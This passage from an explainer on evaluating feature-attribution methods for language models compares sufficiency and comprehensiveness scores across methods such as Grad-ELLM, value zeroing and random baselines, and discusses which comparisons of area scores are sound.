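Before the correction, the methods kept very different numbers of words. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, the expected number ranged from 8 for value zeroing, which blanks out a token's internal representation and measures the effect, to 80 for random scores. Random scores had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, second only to Grad-ELLM, the method Huang and Chan propose, which kept 62 words and scored 0.138. Value zeroing came last with 0.032. After the correction, value zeroing was second with 0.592 and random scores were last with 0.551.

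The correction makes the test fairer, but the results still need careful interpretation. Grad-ELLM has the best average soft comprehensiveness on both language models that Huang and Chan tested. For Llama, its lead comes from a single dataset, BoolQ, where scores above 2 dominate the average. On the other four datasets it averages 0.550, behind value zeroing at 0.568, attention at 0.567 and DeepLIFT at 0.552. For Mistral, the other model, two gradient-based methods average lower than random scores. Most methods also beat random scores only when the test keeps or removes more than about half of the text. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

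### Which comparisons are sound

The safest use of an area score is to compare two explanations of the same prediction by the same model, with the same output, operator and removal steps. Higher comprehensiveness then means that removing words in that explanation's order lowers the output earlier under that operator. If the lead persists under a second operator, a check Basu and Chakraborty recommend in *ICE*, it is unlikely to come from a match between the explanation and the first operator. Averages over many texts can be compared in the same way if every explanation covers the same texts. An average lead doesn't show that the explanation is better for each text, or whether its top words act alone or together.

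Comparing two models requires normalised scores and each model's own random control. Raw scores from different papers are rarely worth comparing because papers average over different steps. For soft metrics, the explanations must also keep the same expected amount of text.

An explanation optimised for an area score needs evidence other than that score. Planted words are the best evidence so far, because the experimenter knows which words should come first. Comparing the area scores of two optimised explanations mostly shows which search worked better.

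When comprehensiveness and sufficiency give conflicting results, the choice between them must depend on the purpose of the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues discuss lenders in the United States, who must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Comprehensiveness would test whether the rejection depended on the stated reasons, and sufficiency would test whether those reasons alone would have been enough for a rejection. If an applicant had two equally serious problems, naming only one could pass the sufficiency test but fail the comprehensiveness test, because fixing that problem alone would not have changed the decision.
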